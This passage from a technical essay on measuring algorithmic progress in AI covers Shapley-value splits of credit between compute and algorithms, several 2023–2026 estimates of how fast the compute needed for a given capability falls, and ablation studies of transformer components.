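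More compute with the old algorithm raises effective compute by 6 powers of ten. The new algorithm with the old compute raises it by 0.90, because an 8-fold gain is about 10^0.90. Both changes together raise it by 8.54, because the million-fold rise in compute adds 6 and a further 350-fold gain adds about 2.54.

| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then the algorithm | 6.00 | 2.54 |
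| Algorithm first, then compute | 7.64 | 0.90 |
| Average of the two orders | 6.82 (80%) | 1.72 (20%) |

The last row is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined it by arranging the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each player's value is the average amount by which the group's earnings rise when that player joins those who came before. With two factors there are only two orders, so the rule is:

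credit = ½ × (gain alone + gain when added second)

The Shapley credit is ½ × (6 + 7.64) = 6.82 for compute and ½ × (0.90 + 2.54) = 1.72 for the algorithm. The two credits add up to the total of 8.54.

The same result comes from dividing the total into three parts. Compute alone gives 6 and the algorithm alone gives 0.90, which leaves 1.64 that appears only when the developer has both. The Shapley value assigns half of this interaction, 0.82, to each factor. In one of Shapley's examples, a landowner who does no work shares a crop with labourers who own no land. With a single labourer, neither can produce anything without the other, and each gets half the crop.

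No experiment can show that half is the correct proportion, because neither factor produces any of the interaction alone. The argument for the rule is mathematical. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, lists the properties that single it out:

- The credits add up to the total.
- Factors that contribute equally get equal credit.
- A factor that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Dividing two gains separately and then adding the credits gives the same answer as dividing their sum.

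Another rule divides the interaction in proportion to what each factor achieves alone, which gives the algorithm 13% instead of 20%. That rule satisfies the first three properties but not the last.

The extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how much an interaction can change the shares. Let T rise from 1 to a million and A from 1 to 10,000. Better algorithms alone add nothing because there is too little compute to use them, more compute alone adds 6 powers of ten, and both together add 10. The Shapley credit for algorithms is therefore 2, or 20% of the total. Under the conventional equation, the two changes also add 10 powers of ten, but algorithms get 40% of the credit.

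### Image classifiers

Ho and colleagues took their use of Shapley values from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), a study of about a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. Most papers did not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the design of each network or from the number of processors and the training time. They left out re-implementations of older models, which might benefit from newer software, and kept at most three models from each paper.

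Their measure of performance was top-1 accuracy, which is how often the model's single best guess is right. They fitted this formula:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (Y − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (Y − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and Y is the year. C and D are effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale. Because the two parts multiply, a shortage of either limits accuracy, so extra images do little for a model with too little compute. The formula behaves much like the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues but uses training compute instead of model size, because that fitted the data better.

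Algorithms double effective compute every ln 2 × α_compute/α_year years. The fitted values, α_compute = 0.154 and α_year = 0.159, give about eight months. The mean over resamples of the data was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The estimated improvement in the use of data was much smaller and could not be distinguished from zero.

This is nearly twice as fast as the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by matching AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to AlexNet being an easy target, since a harder target makes algorithmic progress look faster. Their formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than a month for 88%. But it still gives less than eight months at AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, so the choice of target cannot explain most of the gap. They also suggest that Hernandez and Brown's method missed savings from better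 software libraries. The interval is wide enough to include both estimates.

To divide the credit, Erdil and Besiroglu used the formula to predict accuracy for a pair of models and changed the date, the compute and the number of images one at a time. Three factors can change in six different orders, and each factor's credit is its average gain over all six. The date stands for algorithms. These are some of the pairs:

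| Earlier model | Later model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The best-known summary of these results is Epoch AI's rounded split of 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. This is close to the split for the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, but the algorithms' share ranges from 25% to 71% across all the pairs. That share was highest for the early models, which used no more images than AlexNet, and lower when the comparison started from a later model.

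Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for algorithms between better use of compute and better use of data, and found that better use of compute got 4 to 11 times as much. For language models, Ho and colleagues' formula appears to give most of the credit to better use of data instead. The results are hard to compare because their formula has a term for model size in place of compute, and because its split between the two kinds of efficiency is poorly determined.

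### Language models

Ho and colleagues divided the fall in predicted perplexity among four factors: larger models, more training data, and how efficiently developers used each. The table combines the two efficiency factors into the share for algorithms. The remainder in each case went to larger models and more data.

| Earlier model | LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
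| Recurrent network (2012) | 41% | 33% | 25% | 19% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) | | 21% | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Transformer (2018) | | | 5% | 7% | 13% |

Algorithms got 41% of the credit for the step from the 2012 recurrent network to the 2016 LSTM, 19% from that recurrent network to GPT-3, and 7% from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues summarize the results as 60% to 95% for scaling and 5% to 40% for algorithms. These ranges show the spread across the twelve pairs, with scaling's share running from about 59% for the 2012 recurrent network and the LSTM to 95% for the transformer and GPT-2. They are not confidence intervals, and the individual shares have no error bars.

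Scaling gets much more credit in most of the table than the 58% from the logarithmic split, largely because the 58% comes from average growth rates, while the models in the table had been close to the state of the art and some were far larger than their predecessors. Suppose a model used 10,000 times as much compute as one from three years earlier. If efficiency doubles every eight months, it rises about 23-fold in that time, and compute gets about 75% of the logarithmic total. If compute had grown at its average rate, it would have risen 64-fold and its share would have been 57%.

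The two calculations also measure different things. The logarithmic split divides growth in effective compute through 2023, while the Shapley table divides the fall in perplexity, on a linear scale, through Gopher in 2021. The table also relies on a formula in which enlarging a model lowers perplexity substantially, but models barely improve over time in how efficiently they use their size. In the comparison between the 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, larger models got 49% of the credit and better use of model size got 2%.

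Ho and colleagues say that the table "weakly supports" their view that scaling mattered more than algorithms. They attribute the falling share for algorithms to investment in compute, which grew faster than algorithms improved, especially after GPT-2 in 2019. They find a slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer a less convincing explanation, because the estimated rate of progress did not clearly fall after 2018.

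### Limits of the shares

In these formulas, algorithmic efficiency depends only on the date, so the shares do not measure what any particular innovation contributed. For example, algorithms got 21% of the credit for the step from the 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer, but this reflects about two years of average progress. The formula would have given the same gain in efficiency if the 2018 model had been another LSTM.

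The shares also depend on predictions for models that nobody built. To divide the credit for the improvement from the 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, the formula must predict how a network with 2012 algorithms would have performed at GPT-3's size and with GPT-3's training data. Four factors, each with an old and a new value, make 16 combinations, and only two are real models. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their formula may predict poorly for models very different from the ones they fitted it to.

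Errors in the formula cause errors in the shares. In the earlier example with artificial data, three sets of values fitted equally well but give algorithms 46%, 28% or 10% of the credit for the falling data penalty. Selection bias would also distort the shares, giving algorithms too much credit if it made extra data look less useful than it is.

The choice of units can also matter. When Erdil and Besiroglu replaced accuracy with the log odds of a correct answer, most shares changed by only a percentage point or two. The worked example is much more sensitive. If gains in effective compute are measured as multiples of the starting value instead of in powers of ten, compute alone gives a gain of about a million, the algorithm alone gives 7, and the two together give about 350 million. Nearly all of the total is now interaction, so the Shapley value gives each factor about 50%, compared with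 20% for the algorithm in the logarithmic version.

How researchers group the factors can also change the result. In one of Sempere's examples, a government provides vaccinations and a small charity's reminders persuade another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them. If the government is counted as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000. A study that divided compute into hardware, money and training time could therefore report a different share for algorithms than one that treated compute as a single factor.

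Even a share free of all these problems would not measure how much capability a developer would lose without an algorithm. In the worked example, the algorithm's credit of 1.72 powers of ten is a factor of about 53, but a developer with the larger compute budget would lose a factor of 350 by going back to the old algorithm. Going back to the old compute budget instead would mean losing 7.64 powers of ten. The two losses add up to about 10.2 powers of ten, more than the 8.54 being divided, because each includes the whole interaction. For a developer who already has the compute, the 350-fold loss is the relevant figure.

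The loss can also be smaller than the credit. Sempere gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it. The loss from removing one is therefore zero, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

An algorithm that two laboratories discover independently is a similar case, except that they also need compute to use it. Shapley's example of a market in gloves has the same structure. A pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one person has a left glove and two others each have a right glove, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. If one of the right gloves disappeared, the remaining pair would still be worth a dollar. Each laboratory would likewise get some credit for the algorithm, although the other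 could build just as much without its discovery.

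## Estimates for models released since 2023

The data behind the eight-month doubling time end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. Developers have since put much more effort into the training that follows, and researchers mostly compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Several studies have estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score has fallen, and their central estimates range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 a year.

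### Catch-up and frontier progress

These estimates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model, from frontier progress, the amount that algorithmic improvements raise the capability of the best models for a given growth in compute. Catch-up progress can be measured from release dates, scores and compute estimates, but measuring frontier progress requires estimating what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them.

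Catch-up may be faster because developers who follow a leader can train on the leading model's output, know that the capability is possible, and may learn how the leader achieved it. On the other hand, if extra compute improves models only slightly at the frontier, matching the gain from a better algorithm there would take a very large increase in compute.

Whether developers behind the frontier ever catch up depends partly on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer with a fixed budget eventually converges with the frontier on any measure that has a maximum, such as a percentage score, but may never do so on a measure without one.

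### The cheapest model at each level of capability

Scher measured catch-up directly. He took capability scores from the Intelligence Index, which the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging scores from ten benchmarks. He took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates, keeping only the models whose estimates Epoch AI rates as confident or likely. He then chose a minimum score, listed the models that reached it, and kept each model that had used less compute than every earlier model on the list. A straight line fitted to the remaining models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

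For a score of 20, for example, 51 models qualified and eight of them set records, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. The line through those eight records falls by a factor of 8.6 a year. Scher repeated this for scores from 5 to 65 in steps of five. Two models reached 65, but only one set a record, so there is no line for that score.

| Minimum score | Models that reached it | Record-setters | Yearly fall in compute |
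|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 5.7× |

The median of these slopes is 16× a year, so the compute needed halves about every three months. Scher also took a weighted mean on the logarithmic scale, weighting each score by how much he trusted its line and excluding scores of 50 or more. The result was 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, or a halving every two months.

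The weighted mean depends heavily on the implausible line for a score of 45. Without that line, it would be about 25×. Every line for a score of 30 or more spans less than nine months, and the one for 50 spans five weeks, so their yearly factors are extrapolations.

Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He tested the trend on two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to about 40× a year. The comparison removes differences between developers, but Scher picked these models partly because both were unusually efficient when they came out.

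### Why the measured rate may be too high

Each line is based on two to eight models, and the method selects the models with the lowest compute estimates. If Epoch AI's estimate for one model is much too low, that model sets the record and makes the line steeper, while an estimate that is too high usually has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because of such errors, which he then corrected.

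A trend line that starts with a wasteful model overstates algorithmic progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after xAI's Grok 3 and scored in the same range with much less estimated compute, but nobody made an algorithmic advance of that size in a week. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

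Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments on Scher's post that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were responsible for the results, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient algorithms. When Scher removed both models, the weighted mean was 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong but still objected that a method whose results vary so widely is unreliable.

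Distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a larger one, is a more basic problem for these estimates. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one on its answers with 10²⁴ FLOP. If the small model performs as well, the estimates show a hundredfold saving in compute, because the figure for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute.

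Scher argues that estimates of catch-up should include distilled models, since later developers can learn from existing models. Including them is reasonable if the question is how soon others can match a capability, but the resulting estimate doesn't measure what a developer could do without a stronger teacher model. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to match the resulting model but can't produce a better one at 10²⁵ FLOP.

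Some of the measured gain may come from training for the tests. Shah notes that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to particular benchmarks, and that test questions spread into training data over time. The Intelligence Index also gives heavy weight to newer kinds of task, such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so older models look worse than they did on the tasks of their time. Artificial Analysis labels some of the older models' scores as estimates and doesn't explain how it made them. Scher found similar rates when he limited the analysis to the period from July 2024 onward, which leaves out most of those models.

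Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. Developers train them to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so each use takes more compute. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model cost more to run on the benchmarks because it produced many more tokens. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous capabilities, since running a model through one harmful task is cheap. Shah thinks the cost of use does matter for economically valuable work, and that training compute alone is no longer a good measure of what a capability costs.

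Scher and Shah were closer on the numbers than on the method. Shah agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up. Both forecast the least compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 29 September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this Chinese model used 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Scher forecast 1.9×10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold saving, and Shah forecast 3×10²³ FLOP, a saving of about 13-fold. Shah added that such a forecast would overstate what he regards as algorithmic progress.

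### Combining 38 benchmarks into one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them to get a longer record. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four of the benchmarks, and fitted this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

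C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The units are arbitrary, so Ho, Denain and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

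To estimate algorithmic progress, they related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained at several sizes with the same methods. Differences within such a family come from compute, so the trend over time cannot distort k the way it can in a regression on models from many years. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each.

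The average k was 0.168. Subtracting k × ln F from a model's capability gives its b. Among the most capable models, excluding those known to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same rise with compute alone would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year, so the main estimate is 6× a year.

The families disagree about k, and the estimate is very sensitive to it:

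| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

The estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on k. At a k of 0.168, a yearly capability gain of 0.55 units is worth about a 26-fold increase in effective compute. Physical compute grew about fivefold a year, which leaves a little over fivefold for algorithms. At a k of 0.12, the same gain is worth about a 98-fold increase, which leaves nearly 20-fold. A smaller k means that compute adds less capability, so algorithms must account for more of the improvement. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

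Other choices raised or lowered the estimate. Keeping distilled models, which added a fourth family, gave 5× a year. Following the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable ones, gave 9×. Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7× or 3.5×, depending on the set of leading models. That approach makes k too large because newer models had both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute.

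An ordinary least-squares regression that includes the release date gave 20×, with a 95% interval from 7× to 40×. Like the eight-month estimate, this regression can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of time. Two regressions on mostly the same models gave 2.7× and 20×, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the formula includes the date.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a direct comparison much like Scher's. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability and measured how fast the lowest compute in each band fell. The rates in the ten bands ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×. They put these results in an appendix because they consider them less reliable. Scher objects that the direct comparison uses more models than the 12 used to estimate k, but the extra models don't help much when one or two unusual ones can set the slope of a band.

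Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for benchmark tuning by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks that AI companies publicize with those estimated from benchmarks that companies don't. The publicized benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so the test did not find clear evidence of tuning. With only 19 benchmarks, it could have missed a moderate effect.

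### Separating developers from the general trend

The regression of Ho and colleagues treats all developers as equally good on a given date, and Whitfill's objection starts from that assumption. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relaxed it by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and compared them on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They adjusted the scores for guessing and converted each score y to log odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). Their formula is:

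log odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress that all developers share, and the rest is specific to each model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log odds. Among models with the same compute and the same kind of developer, those from the last of three periods had log odds 0.69 higher than those from the first. Matching that gain by scaling would take about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is equivalent to increasing compute roughly 3.5× a year.

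In the regression, however, the whole 3.5× gain comes in the first step and none afterwards, because the effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain was only about 2.2× and not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

Differences between developers and between models were larger. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Even after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Controlling for developer therefore addresses only part of Whitfill's objection, because the estimate can still be biased if a company puts more compute into the models that looked most promising in its early tests.

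Mertens and colleagues then broke down the gain from Llama 2 70B, their best model from the first period, to GPT-4.5, their best from the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log odds. Scaling contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. By their calculation, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

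Mertens and colleagues' comparison relies on a 5,000-fold rise in compute, which is probably much too large. Their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, comes from a website that estimates undisclosed quantities. It is eight times the largest training run that Epoch AI has identified. The low end of the range is Llama 2, which used about a 25th of the compute of GPT-4, a model from the same period. By their formula, the 25-fold rise from GPT-4 to the largest known run would add about 1.1 to the log odds, not far above the 0.7 from shared progress. Scaling still contributed most when they repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that website. The ranking is therefore plausible, but the 80% to 90% share they report for compute is not well supported.

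Algorithms mattered more for small models. The least compute a major developer used to reach an adjusted score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for a Google model to 10^21.4 for an Nvidia model. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to this drop. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the drop was nearly 8,000-fold. The same dataset thus gives a 7.5-fold gain for the average model and a far larger one for the model that reached a low score with the least compute. Scher's method measures the second gain, which helps explain his high rates.

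### Prices, company figures and reasoning models

Prices provide evidence about models whose training compute is secret. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. Prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper and when competition reduces profits. The researchers therefore looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. Scher reports that this left an efficiency gain of about 3× a year.

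The price per token has fallen much faster, by a median of about 37× a year across the levels Scher examined. But a reasoning model may use many times more tokens for the same task, so the price of completing a benchmark is a better measure. Scher takes the price evidence as a modest reason to expect slower catch-up in training than his method suggests. The two rates need not match, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, not training it.

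Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. He guessed that together they amount to about 4× a year, up from 1.68× in a 2020 paper by his team, but gave no data for the newer figure. His examples include running a model more efficiently on its hardware, which would not show up in a count of training operations.

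According to Epoch AI's survey of the literature, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models improved efficiency about tenfold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. At the eight-month rate, a tenfold gain would have taken more than two years. The tenfold gain is not a yearly rate, because a developer can adopt the technique only once, although later refinements may add to the gain. The estimate also depends on the choice of tests, because reasoning in steps helps most with mathematics and science.

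Frontier capability on the combined index of Ho, Denain and colleagues rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the acceleration began some months before the first of these models came out, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it wrongly found one 38% of the time on average.

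Other estimates for post-training have even less support. Epoch AI's survey includes a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute would. It also includes an informal figure of 3× a year from Anthropic's safety policy, given without reasoning. If post-training did contribute 3× a year on top of a similar rate for pre-training, the two would multiply to about 9× a year.

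### Whether similar figures confirm one another

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving (about 2.8× a year), Amodei's 4× and the price-based 3× agree by coincidence. He says each describes something different, so they don't independently confirm one another.

The eight-month figure concerns the compute needed to predict text. Byrnes thinks most of the improvement came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models. A regression would keep showing progress from such a change for years after the algorithm had stopped improving. He puts the gain from all other improvements to the core training method since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

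He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity and then buy more chips, which are harder to coordinate, so that utilization falls to 40%. If its engineers restore utilization to 60%, the company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who measures compute in operations performed has already counted it as growth in compute. Such gains also can't sustain an exponential trend for long, because utilization can't exceed 100%. The price-based figure seems right to him, but he attributes most of it to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their output, and users can switch to a cheaper model for the same quality.

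Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold saving in seven years. He attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware and divides the remaining factor of 100 (about 1.9× a year) between better data, better training methods and better use of the hardware. This division is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and wrote the post quickly. His objection to counting the three figures as confirmation doesn't depend on that guess, because a price per answer, a loss on Wikipedia text and a company's internal savings can change at different rates.

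### The estimates side by side

In Epoch AI's February 2026 article, Anson Ho weighed most of this evidence and gave a best guess of 10× a year, but he had doubts about the figure. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look very different. He expects that much of the gap comes from better data and from algorithms that help more at large scale. As a separate check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that was trained with about the same compute but scores much higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. That comparison gave 2× to 5× a year.

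Later work has used these numbers without narrowing them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper, cites a range from 3× to 60× a year to argue that limits on AI based on training compute would have to tighten over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes its efficiency rate from earlier studies and notes that their estimates differ by an order of magnitude. It simulates whether AI research could keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

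Entries in the last column of the table below are confidence or credible intervals if they include a percentage, and otherwise ranges across the models or levels compared.

| Measure | Period | What is held fixed | Yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, regression | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× (90% in the paper's abstract, 95% in Epoch AI's survey) |
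| Scher, median slope | 2023–2025 | Intelligence Index score | 16× | 2× to 30,000× |
| Scher, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Intelligence Index score | about 60× | |
| Scher, overall expectation | 2023–2026 | Capability | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | up to 2025 | Combined capability index | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, ordinary regression | up to 2025 | Combined capability index | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
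| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct observation | up to 2025 | Combined capability index | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score and type of developer | about 3.5× | |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, prices | up to 2025 | Benchmark score | about 3× | |
| Amodei, informal guess | 2025 | Capability for a given training cost | about 4× | |
| Ho and Berg, reasoning models | one-time gain | GPQA and MATH scores | about 10× once | |
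| Anson Ho, best guess | 2026 | Capability, counting all training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

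## Algorithms whose gains grow with training compute

Estimates from released models can't show which innovations produced the gains, and most assume an innovation helps equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues addressed both problems by training language models with and without specific innovations. Most of the innovations they tested saved less than half of the compute. The largest gain, from replacing LSTMs with transformers, grew with the size of the training run.

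### From an ablation to a compute-equivalent gain

To measure a compute-equivalent gain with an ablation, researchers train a full model and a second model that uses the older version of one component. The gain is the compute the second model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the full model needs to reach the same loss.

Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They trained each version on 20 tokens of web text per parameter and tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

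| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding, which marks the order of tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
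| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

These figures count only arithmetic operations. RMSNorm and the newer schedules also make training more stable, and other innovations shorten training without changing the number of operations.

### Why separate gains do not multiply

Researchers have usually assumed that gains from separate algorithmic improvements multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold improvement together give a sixfold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a "Retro" transformer, which combines the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

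The same thing happened in the comparison with an LSTM. Multiplying the gain from LSTM to Retro transformer by the gains from the later changes predicts a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Both figures imply a gain of about 6× from LSTM to Retro transformer, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from overlap among the later changes.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the overlap with a comparison to cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Likewise, removing a component from a modern transformer may reduce performance by more than the component improved it when developers first adopted it. In Shapley value terms, an ablation measures only what a component contributes when it is added last. If components work better together, adding up these contributions overstates their combined gain.

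The size of the overlap is uncertain. The figures of 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted through many training runs, while comparing individual runs gave 2.7× and 5.9×. The combined gain is below the product with both methods, but for the four later changes it is much further below with the fitted curves.

### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

An ablation at one loss measures an algorithm's gain only at that loss. To describe how the gain changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues define a function f such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old algorithm with compute C. An innovation is scale-invariant if f is the same at every C and scale-dependent if f changes with C. f can also be undefined at some levels, because an old algorithm that stops improving can't match the new one with any amount of compute.

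To estimate f for the step from LSTMs to transformers, they trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They kept the lowest loss that each type of model reached at each level of compute, and assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on this text. They then fitted a curve to the rest of the loss:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

| Model | A | a |
|---|---|---|
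| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The exponent a sets how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. Ten times as much compute lowers the part of the loss above its floor by 19% for the modern transformer and by 14% for the LSTM.

This small difference makes the gap in compute grow with scale. At a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. Getting from 3.4 to 2.5 above the floor takes about 27 times as much compute for the transformer, since (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.093) is about 27, and about 98 times as much for the LSTM. The gap therefore widens by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6, from 7.9× to about 29×. On these curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gap by about 2.4.

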